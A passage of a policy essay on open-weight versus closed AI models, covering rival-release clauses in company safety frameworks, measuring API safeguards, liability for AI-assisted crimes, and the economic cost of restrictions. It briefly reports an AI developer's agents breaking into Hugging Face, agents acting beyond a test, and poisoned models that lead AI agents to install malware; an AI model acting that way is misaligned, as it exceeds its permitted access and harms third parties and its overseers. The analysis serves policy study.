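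If governments restricted new releases, researchers would keep the weights they already have, but they would gradually learn less from them about the newest closed models. A government could reduce this loss by giving approved researchers access to restricted weights, although a graduate student with an unusual idea might find it hard to get approved.

### Unequal oversight

The American review framework of August 2026 covers only closed models, so it raises only their developers' costs. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that, apart from the usual objection about removable safeguards, the administration probably wanted to encourage American companies to release more open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones.

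A review can make a closed model safer, because government testers may find flaws its provider missed. But if a closed provider waited the full 30 days the framework allows and its open-weight rivals did not, it would lose about a third of its three-month lead over the best of them. It would lose less if it used the time for work it had to do anyway.

Some developers might respond by publishing their weights, which would exempt them from the review, but they would lose every safeguard on the API. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards increase investment, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy also describes an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one customer, in which weak safety rules reduced investment. This effect disappears in Tsoy's model, which has several competing customers, so it may depend on how the market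 works.

Other rules favour closed providers. AI Frontiers points out that a closed provider controls who uses its model, so it can more easily comply with licensing and export controls and manage uncertain liability. Together, this essay and the August framework, which came a year later, suggest that neither open nor closed developers face heavier rules in every area. The effect on API security depends on whether a particular rule makes a closed provider improve its safeguards or makes it easier to drop them.

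### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Companies rarely explain their spending on safeguards, but some publish safety policies that say what they may do if a competitor is less careful. These passages are the best documentary evidence that futility affects providers' decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each treat this case differently.

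| Company | How a rival's weak safeguards matter | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower the safeguards it requires in the same risk area | It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise |
| Google | It may judge that its own release adds little risk | It also considers how well its mitigations work, how widely it will release the model, and past incidents |
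| Anthropic | It doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | It promises a separate set of protections whatever its rivals do |

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The framework concerns only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The clause therefore does not cover safeguards against ordinary fraud or the theft of one company's data.

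The promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It might work between two closed providers, because the more careful one could relax only until it was slightly stricter than the other, and the less careful one couldn't relax at all.

An open-weight rival makes the promise much weaker. Users can remove the rival model's safeguards, so almost any safeguard on OpenAI's API would be more protective than the rival's. The main limit would then be OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk mustn't meaningfully rise. But if people seeking to misuse a model could easily get an equally capable one elsewhere, OpenAI could argue that weaker safeguards on its API would add little risk.

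Under the framework, rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, but only the clause requires an announcement. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards on a new model partly because of a rival's release, and outsiders might never find out.

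However, a rival's release can't change how OpenAI classifies a model's biological capability, because the company's framework measures the model's help to novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism as soon as OpenAI published it in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes at the frontier and repeated the conditions.

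Google has a less conspicuous version in its April 2026 framework, which lists the abilities and mitigations of other public models among the factors it considers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Google writes that if similar models have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The rule doesn't require Google to confirm anything about the rival, announce that the comparison affected its decision, or remain stricter than the rival.

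Google also compares the security of its weights with other companies' and may accept a level of protection that matches what they apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. This is harder to justify by arguing that stronger protection would be futile. If a rival's weights are poorly guarded but nobody has stolen them, thieves don't yet have an equal model, and a theft from Google would give them one.

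Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic gives a reason much like OpenAI's: if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

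Some of Anthropic's protections don't depend on what competitors do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises filters at least as strong as its first published ones, along with access controls and continued testing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that these commitments are unilateral, while some former commitments are now recommendations. Anthropic also commits to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so, which works in the opposite direction to OpenAI's clause.

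Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. One noted that earlier writing about such policies had already discussed "escape clauses" for cases where rivals didn't cooperate. Another accepted this but thought it would be strange to read the original promise to delay a model as applying only if competitors delayed theirs.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, set risk thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A competitor's release could therefore take a Meta model below the threshold, because a model can't uniquely enable something that another model already makes possible. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose which capabilities to track, and one of its tests is whether a harm would be "net new".

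These policies come mostly from American companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published one, none of them Chinese. The companies whose open-weight releases were most likely to make the clauses relevant had mostly not made comparable promises.

### Whether anyone has used the clauses

OpenAI appears never to have announced a change under its clause, though it probably had an opportunity. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, and open-weight models have since trailed closed ones by less than a year, so some open-weight model has probably reached a similar level. However, OpenAI treated its own model as High as a precaution, and it might want stronger evidence about another developer's model.

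OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and isolated risky research work from the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI made these changes weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

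These measures mainly protect against OpenAI's own models during training and testing, so they are weaker evidence about how it treats customers. The futility argument hardly applies to them, because a break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents would be just as harmful if a rival had released open weights. But OpenAI also required stronger safeguards before releasing Astra. No open-weight model was known to match Astra, so stopping it from helping an attacker could still prevent harm.

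Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework. The August announcement doesn't mention the rival-release clause. When OpenAI rated Astra in September, it still referred to its April 2025 framework.

Another OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. Its rule for accepting risk refers to the scale and probability of harm and the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, but not to weaker safeguards at other companies. OpenAI uses this framework together with its Preparedness Framework. Even if it relaxed the Preparedness Framework in response to a rival, it would still have to meet its legal duties.

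Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, had "not yet arisen". But Anthropic had already changed its commitments to prepare for that situation. The prospect of less careful rivals can affect a company's promises before any rival has forced a decision.

It is harder to tell whether Google has relied on its rule, which it could have used for every model since April 2026 or for none. The comparison with other models is one part of an ordinary internal judgement, so there may be no separate event to report.

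### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have measured how open-weight releases, or restrictions on them, affect the security of closed APIs. Tsoy's work and the research on AI races are theoretical. The safety policies show that providers think about rivals, but not how much harder or easier this has made any API to misuse.

Researchers could measure an API's safeguards before and after a major open-weight release. The simplest method would be to send the API the same set of harmful requests each month and record how many it blocks. They would also need to try to get past the safeguards, since a filter can block every obvious request and still fail against a persistent user. And they would need to send harmless requests, because a provider can block more misuse by refusing more requests of every kind.

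A change in safeguards after the release might have another cause, so the researcher would need a comparison. An open-weight model usually matches closed ones at some tasks but not others. If futility affects providers, their safeguards should weaken more for the tasks the open-weight model has matched than for the rest. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of harmful request | Blocked before the release | Blocked after | Change |
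|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the new open-weight model does equally well | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Tasks it does much worse | 88% | 91% | +3 points |

The API became better at blocking requests of the second kind, perhaps because the provider improved its filters generally. If blocking of the first kind would otherwise have improved by the same amount, the release reduced protection against those requests by nine percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

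OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026, citing its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities. GLM-5.2 had come out in June and Kimi K3 in July, so a simple before-and-after comparison could misleadingly suggest that open-weight releases make closed providers more careful.

Providers also change their models every few months, so a new result might reflect the model rather than the filter around it. They may adjust their safeguards before a rival's release if they expect it. Because a closed provider responds to all its competitors at once, the researcher would struggle to separate the effect of an open-weight release from that of a new closed model released in the same month.

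A general restriction on open-weight releases would give more direct evidence, but no government has imposed one yet. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which is probably too short for other companies to change their safeguards. China's draft export rules could provide a test if Beijing no longer approved open releases automatically.

Even good evidence about the effects of releases might not predict the effects of a restriction. A release might immediately weaken a provider's reasons to secure its API, but a restriction might restore them only slowly, because misusers can keep using the models already released until those fall behind newer ones.

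Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute are well placed to make the comparison, since they already attack closed providers' safeguards with the companies' permission. They would have to run the same tests on several APIs for a year or more, and keep the prompts secret so that providers couldn't train their filters on them. They would also have to start before the next major release, because they can't test safeguards that a provider has already replaced.

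## Who bears the risk that remains

When neither a release restriction nor an API's safeguards prevent a crime, the victim usually bears the loss. Courts can shift that loss to a company whose model the criminal used to commit the crime, which would also give the company more reason to prevent later crimes. But when the model has open weights, the people most at fault often can't be found or can't pay, and the companies that could pay have good legal defences.

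### One attack on a hospital

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights under the MIT licence. A hobbyist trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests and posts the altered copy on a hosting site. A criminal runs that copy on a rented cloud server and uses it to break into an American hospital and lock its files. The hospital spends $10 million on recovery, and a patient suffers a lasting injury because doctors can't see her records.

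The table gives the likely position of each party if the hospital sued.

| Party | Duty under US law | What its licence or terms disclaim | Can the hospital find it? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reasonable care, but it can blame the later crime | All warranties and liability | Yes, though perhaps abroad | Usually |
| Hobbyist | Reasonable care; more exposed if the copy was meant for crime | Usually the same as the developer | Often only a username | Rarely |
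| Hosting site | Little, unless it knew of the danger | Responsibility for users' files | Yes | Usually |
| Cloud company | Little, unless it knew of the crime | Most liability to its customers | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal | Full civil and criminal liability | Nothing | Seldom | Seldom |

The hospital may not know whom to sue, because it can't tell from the ransomware which model helped write it. Unless police seize the criminal's server, the hospital may never learn that AI was involved.

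Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable. A real model might combine the work of five hobbyists, rather than the one in the hospital's case.

### What the hospital would have to prove

To win a negligence claim against the developer, the hospital must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that courts compensate. American courts are reluctant to make a company protect strangers from criminals. They often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between an earlier mistake and the harm, unless the danger of that kind of crime is what made the conduct careless. The hospital would argue that this exception applies because developers know how quickly people can remove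 a model's refusals.

The developer could also make the marginal-risk argument in court, claiming that the criminal would otherwise have downloaded an equally good model. A judge might reject this because the criminal did use the developer's model. Another obstacle to recovering damages is that courts often refuse to award them in negligence cases for purely financial losses. That rule would limit the hospital's claim more than the injured patient's.

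The developer's own tests would be important evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI, for example, could show that it had tested how dangerous gpt-oss could be made before deciding to publish it. Not testing would look careless, but publishing a model despite a known danger would look worse, so the threat of a lawsuit may discourage some companies from testing or from recording what they find.

The hospital could also sue under product liability law. This can require less proof of carelessness, but the hospital must show that the product was defective, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app after her son's suicide. That ruling concerned a hosted app, and a court could treat a file of weights differently.

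In many states, someone who claims that a design is defective must describe a reasonable alternative. The victim of a biological attack could point to filtering the training data. The victim of a ransomware attack may have no such alternative to offer, because the skills for repairing software and attacking it overlap so much. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate proposal that would drop the requirement where a design is "manifestly unreasonable".

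The hobbyist's changes give the developer another defence, since manufacturers often escape liability when somebody else has substantially altered the product. Under the same Senate proposal, a deployer (a person or company that puts a model to use) would count as the model's developer if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. This rule is sensible for a company that alters a model and sells it, but if the hobbyist is anonymous, the hospital would have a claim it could not collect on.

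### Licences and hosting

The MIT licence provides the weights "as is" and disclaims liability for any claim arising from them. The hospital never accepted that licence, so the disclaimer doesn't stop it from suing. The disclaimer mainly affects people who downloaded the model, such as a business seeking compensation because the model failed.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Meta can't expect to collect from a ransomware gang but could from a bank, so in practice the clause moves risk from Meta to the legitimate companies that build on its models. Licences also commonly forbid criminal use, which lets the developer take action against a hobbyist who breaks the terms but doesn't oblige it to.

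The hosting site would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from many lawsuits over material other people post. Courts haven't settled whether model weights count as such material. The site and the cloud company could both cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because the group's supporters used their services. Their position would be much weaker if they had ignored a report about the model or the server.

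### If the model were closed

If the criminal had instead used a closed model through an API, one company would have trained the model, run it, and kept the account records and logs, which a court could order it to hand over. The hospital might learn from them that the company's systems had been flagging the account for three weeks and nobody had closed it. The hospital could hardly get such evidence if the criminal had run a private copy.

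The hospital could still lose a suit against the provider. The provider would say that a criminal deceived it, perhaps with a key stolen from an honest customer, and would cite its spending on filters and monitoring as evidence of reasonable care. Its terms of service wouldn't bind the hospital, but they probably limit what the provider owes the customer whose key was stolen. Closed access gives a victim a defendant who can pay and a record of what happened, but it doesn't settle whether the defendant did anything wrong.

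### Cases so far

No court appears to have ordered a developer to compensate the victim of a crime committed with weights it had published. Most known cases are against the people who used the model.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of real women and girls into fake nude images. The city attorney's office said people had adapted open-source image models to do this. It could identify some of the operators only by placeholder names, and one company later settled for $100,000. Prosecutors likewise charged the Wisconsin man who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children, rather than the model's developer.

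Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The case was about copyright and trade marks, so it is little guide to how a court would treat a claim for injury.

### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't use a licence to escape liability to the injured person.

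If the attack had happened in Lyon, the patient might have a claim but the hospital would not. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. The patient would still have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It is hard to predict whether a court would expect a downloadable model to withstand someone deliberately removing its safeguards. If the court did, the criminal's part in the harm wouldn't reduce what the developer owed.

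The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A university that gives away a model would probably be exempt. Software counts as commercial if its supplier charges for it or takes personal data in return, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. DeepSeek charges nothing for its weights but sells access to the same models through an API, and courts will have to decide whether the free release is part of that business. Meta would find it harder to claim the exemption for a model like Muse Spark Open, because its licence limits commercial use.

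A company that builds an exempt model into a paid product becomes responsible for the model's defects, and anyone who substantially modifies a model outside its maker's control counts as a manufacturer. The exemption therefore protects the original developer and leaves the risk with European firms that use the model.

The hospital would have to sue under its country's ordinary negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell a model.

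### Fault in Chinese courts

China's courts mostly hold a provider liable only if it did something wrong. In a case published in December 2025, a man asked a chatbot about applying to a college and got false information. The chatbot promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and told him to sue, according to Gowling WLG, a law firm. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company and that errors alone don't create liability.

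CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* explains that the court classified generative AI as a service because its quality is not standardised, stable or open to inspection in the way a product's is, and because the court feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. Providers can still be held liable. In June 2026, MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* reported a ruling against a company whose model had produced false statements that damaged someone's reputation.

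On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion to guide lower courts in AI disputes. It draws on existing laws and covers fault, platform liability and who must prove what, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). A summary by 0dev lists open-source software among the opinion's subjects.

The Hangzhou court's reasoning would be awkward to apply to open weights, because a developer that only publishes a file isn't providing a service to the person who downloads it, and the file doesn't change from week to week as a hosted chatbot does. But the court's worry about innovation applies at least as strongly to a company that gives its model away, so a Chinese hospital would probably have to show that the developer had been careless, much as an American hospital would.

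### Proposals to change who pays

The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This rule fits the case of an AI agent that breaks into another company's network during a test. It fits the hospital case less well, because the model did what its user wanted but not what its developer wanted, so liability would depend on whose intentions count.

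Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could therefore adopt stricter liability rules, but California gave up liability provisions to pass its 2025 AI safety law (Winshell, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025). Rep. Lori Trahan has drafted a separate federal bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

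The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, addresses the problem of finding a defendant. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Otherwise, the victim could pursue the deployer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that a foreign developer would have to name an American agent to accept lawsuits before offering its system in the United States. A court could bar a developer that named no agent from deploying its system, but that wouldn't recall files people had already downloaded. Naming an agent wouldn't guarantee payment either, because an agent who accepts legal papers for a Chinese company needn't hold any of the company's money.

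The strictest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers that use more than about 10²⁶ operations in training pay for catastrophes even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm can add up over a year to meet the first three thresholds.

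Under the bill's open-weight clause, someone who publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by that model, or by any model derived from it, within five years of release. The bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm caused by a leading model, with no foreseeability requirement or time limit. If courts read the open-weight clause as replacing the general rule, developers of open-weight models would face lighter liability than developers of closed models.

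This bill would exempt hosting sites, cloud companies, deployers, universities and ordinary users, though victims could still sue them under other laws. Developers couldn't make their customers cover the cost. Our hospital would probably get nothing, because a $10 million attack on one hospital is unlikely to count as a catastrophe.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers smaller harms by treating leading developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. A developer would surely argue that the hobbyist had done so. The institute's two bills treat altered weights in opposite ways, and if the developer's argument succeeded, neither would cover the hospital.

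### Insurance

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures.

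These exclusions mostly concern companies that use or sell AI. The hospital would claim under its cyber insurance, which usually covers ransomware up to a limit, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It might have trouble claiming if the attackers worked for a government, because Lloyd's of London has required its insurers since 2023 to exclude some losses from state-backed cyberattacks.

Legislators could require developers to buy insurance, so that money is available to compensate victims. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that this requirement achieves little unless developers can be held liable. An insurer pays only what the developer legally owes, so if courts never hold developers liable, their premiums won't reflect how dangerous their models are.

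### People who didn't choose the risk

Victims often sue the nearest organisation they can identify. In 2020, a mother sued a hospital in Alabama, alleging that a ransomware attack had disabled equipment that would have warned staff her baby was in distress. The baby later died. The hospital denied wrongdoing. The patient in our example might do the same, leaving the hospital to pay for her injury as well as its own recovery.

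The hospital may share some of the blame if it ran old software with known flaws. But a small hospital can't replace a million-dollar scanner each time someone publishes a more capable model. It has to pay for better defences even though it had no say in the release and may have had no use for the model.

People who appear in fake sexual images usually can't find whoever made them. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal can limit the harm, but it doesn't compensate the victim or delete copies on private computers.

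A business that runs an open-weight model itself chooses some of the risk, though perhaps without knowing how much. It has to supply the filters, logs and access controls that a closed provider would otherwise run. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopting these models are not addressing the risks. The business also loses some legal protection, because large closed providers often promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims, while a free download normally comes with no such promise.

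A model file can itself be dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security site malspark found five tampered "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total and could lead users or their AI agents to install malicious software.

### Who should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. With open-weight models, who that is depends on the harm, as the invented figures below illustrate.

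| Harm | Developer's precaution before release | Deployer's precaution after release |
|---|---|---|
| A novice gets help with a biological weapon | Filtering training data costs $5 million and prevents $50 million of harm | Filters on hosted copies cost $20 million and prevent $10 million |
| A company's chatbot reveals customers' records | Extra training costs $20 million and prevents $5 million of harm | Limiting what the chatbot can read costs $2 million and prevents $15 million |

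Preventing a dollar of harm from the weapon would cost the developer 10 cents and deployers $2. Preventing a dollar of harm from the chatbot would cost the developer $4 and the deployer 13 cents. The deployer, unlike the developer, knows which records its chatbot can read.

Holding deployers liable does little to prevent deliberate attacks, because an attacker can run a private copy of an open-weight model. The attacker is then the deployer, and the threat of a lawsuit won't persuade them to install a filter. The case for holding developers liable is therefore strongest for deliberate crimes, where the developer may be the last responsible party to control the model. LawAI has published another argument for developer liability, which is that developers understand their systems' risks best and should be liable even for dangerous abilities that nobody can prove were foreseeable.

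During the debate over California's SB 1047, Rep. Zoe Lofgren objected that holding original developers liable for other people's use of their models would reduce open release, as Reason reported. She was probably right, because a developer that gives its weights away can't raise prices to cover expected lawsuits, as a closed provider can. Whether fewer releases would be bad depends on the model, since the rule is meant to discourage releases that would do more harm than good.

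Liability also deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. A start-up worth $2 billion can pay for at most 4% of a $50 billion disaster, so it has no financial reason to consider the rest of the loss. A developer outside the court's reach may ignore the loss entirely.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main dispute over liability as whether companies should pay for any harm their AI agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. It adds that open models make it harder to divide responsibility among the developer, the cloud company, the deployer and the user.

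Under negligence law, a developer that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing for any harm that still occurs, so the victim bears it, whereas under strict liability the developer does. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice of rule also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, because a careful company that doesn't have to pay for accidents has little reason to cut back. This matters for open weights because, once a developer has taken the available precautions, the main decision left is whether to publish at all, and negligence law gives it little reason not to.

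Some proposals would reduce liability instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one that offers companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This might produce better information about dangerous models, but victims would lose their claims against those companies.

A reasonable division would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes that they could have made less likely before release, and deployers liable for careless use of a model. The hospital would still go uncompensated, because its loss was too small to be a catastrophe and the deployer was the attacker. A compensation fund could help by paying victims without requiring them to identify the model. American nuclear operators already share the costs of an accident beyond what one plant's insurance covers. A similar fund for AI would have to charge developers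 in proportion to the risk they create, and collecting from Chinese developers would be difficult.

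## What restrictions cost, and how published analyses weigh it

A developer that keeps a model's weights from criminals also keeps them from everyone else. Most of those people lose some money or convenience, which economists can partly measure. It is harder to put a monetary value on other losses, such as a hospital being unable to use a capable model without sending patients' records to another company.

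### Savings for users

The best-known figure, $24.8 billion a year, comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It is an estimate of what users of closed models could have saved in 2025 by switching to open-weight ones. A restriction would not take that money away from them, because they didn't switch.

The data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, and covered May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) and earned about 96% of the revenue, although they cost around six times as much per token. For each closed model, Nagle and Yue looked for an open-weight model that was cheaper and did better on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B, for example, scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million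 tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.

They then calculated that if everyone had made such switches, spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and the method for choosing replacements. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, so they applied the middle figure, 70.6%, to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market.

The same paper also gives an estimate that is more relevant to a ban. Without open-weight models, their users would have had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, which would have cost them between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025. This is much smaller than the paper's better-known figure because relatively few people used open-weight models and because closed providers also sold small, cheap models.

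It is also out of date. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models later handled 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed. If the loss grew in proportion to that share, it would now be about $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion, before allowing for growth in the market. This range is rough because OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, and because prices have changed.

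Neither of Nagle and Yue's figures includes the cost of switching models. Companies build software around a particular model and have to rebuild some of it when they switch, as Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* This is one reason so few had moved to open-weight models. A ban on open-weight models would impose the same cost on companies that had to switch from them to closed models.

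However, some of what users would lose would go to closed providers as profit. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap to competition between hosting companies, and only a little to cheaper technology, so society as a whole would lose less than users would. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the distillation allegations against Chinese developers are true, their models are cheap partly because closed developers paid for much of the work.

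Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Meta commissioned a separate study from the foundation on the economics of open-source AI, according to Nagle's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025). Despite these ties, his paper with Yue doesn't read like advocacy, because its estimate of what open-weight models were actually saving people is low.

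### Competition

Any company with enough computers can sell access to an open-weight model. In 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five sellers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. The average price that summer was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones.

Cheap open-weight models probably also hold down the price of closed ones. Nagle and Yue could not measure this effect, but it may matter more than the direct savings. Closed models earned about 96% of the revenue, so if a ban had let their providers raise prices by a hypothetical 5%, customers would have paid about $1.7 billion more across the market. That is more than Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of the direct loss in 2025.

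Start-ups feel these costs most. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant whose maker replaced Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. One founder told Frank that open models had cut their personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. These examples show that large savings are possible, but people whose switch went badly are less likely to announce it.

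A restriction could also discourage releases that it doesn't forbid. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate how developers decide how open to make their models. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers therefore seem to publish mainly for longer-term gains, and a company that expects tighter rules might conclude that it would never see them.

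### Research

When NTIA considered restrictions in 2024, it collected examples of research that requires access to model weights. In one, researchers used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to find a way to fine-tune it with a tenth of the computing power. An outsider with only API access could not have done this, because the work involved changing how the model was trained. NTIA did not estimate the value of such research as a whole.

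Özcan and colleagues found few economic figures on advanced open-weight models, so they used figures for related activities. A European Commission study estimated that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another study projected that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. These figures are poor guides to the cost of a restriction because open science includes sharing telescope data and medical papers, which would continue even if DeepSeek stopped publishing models.

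Counting what people have built is a more direct measure. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. That is a lot of experimentation, but a medical model that a clinic uses every day counts the same as one that nobody has opened since its author uploaded it. The totals also include models that people altered to remove their safeguards, so they cover some of the harm of openness as well as some of the benefit.

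### Privacy and local use

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers does not have to send its data to the developer. With a closed model, it has to rely on the provider's promise about how it will handle that data, which AI Frontiers calls a "parchment guarantee". This matters to law firms that hold confidential files, and even more to government ministries that hold secret ones.

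Running a model locally also avoids delays and lost connections. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't safely wait for steering instructions from a distant computer. There seems to be no good estimate of the total value of local use.

Most of this would remain possible under a restriction that covered only the largest models. The Atlantic Council reports that manufacturers planned more than thirty laptops for autumn 2026 that could run models with roughly 120 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. A law firm that summarises contracts on a laptop would keep the models it has, and a drone needs an even smaller model.

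### Independence from foreign providers

An American government order of June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, showing foreign customers how quickly they could lose a service. The government later reversed the order, but IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites a Politico report that the episode had "unnerved" executives and might weaken an American programme to sell AI abroad.

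According to Lawfare, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could download it and run it anywhere. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open-weight model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare considers the timing deliberate, but the developers must have trained the models well before the order, so the advertising is better evidence that they were reacting to it than the models are.

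*Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), a *Hindustan Times* opinion article, applies the argument to India. If an Indian bank builds its systems on Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. If it runs a Chinese open-weight model on Indian computers, the bank can keep its queries from foreign companies, and none of them can cut off the service. The article concludes that the Chinese model may leave India more independent, despite the tension between the two countries.

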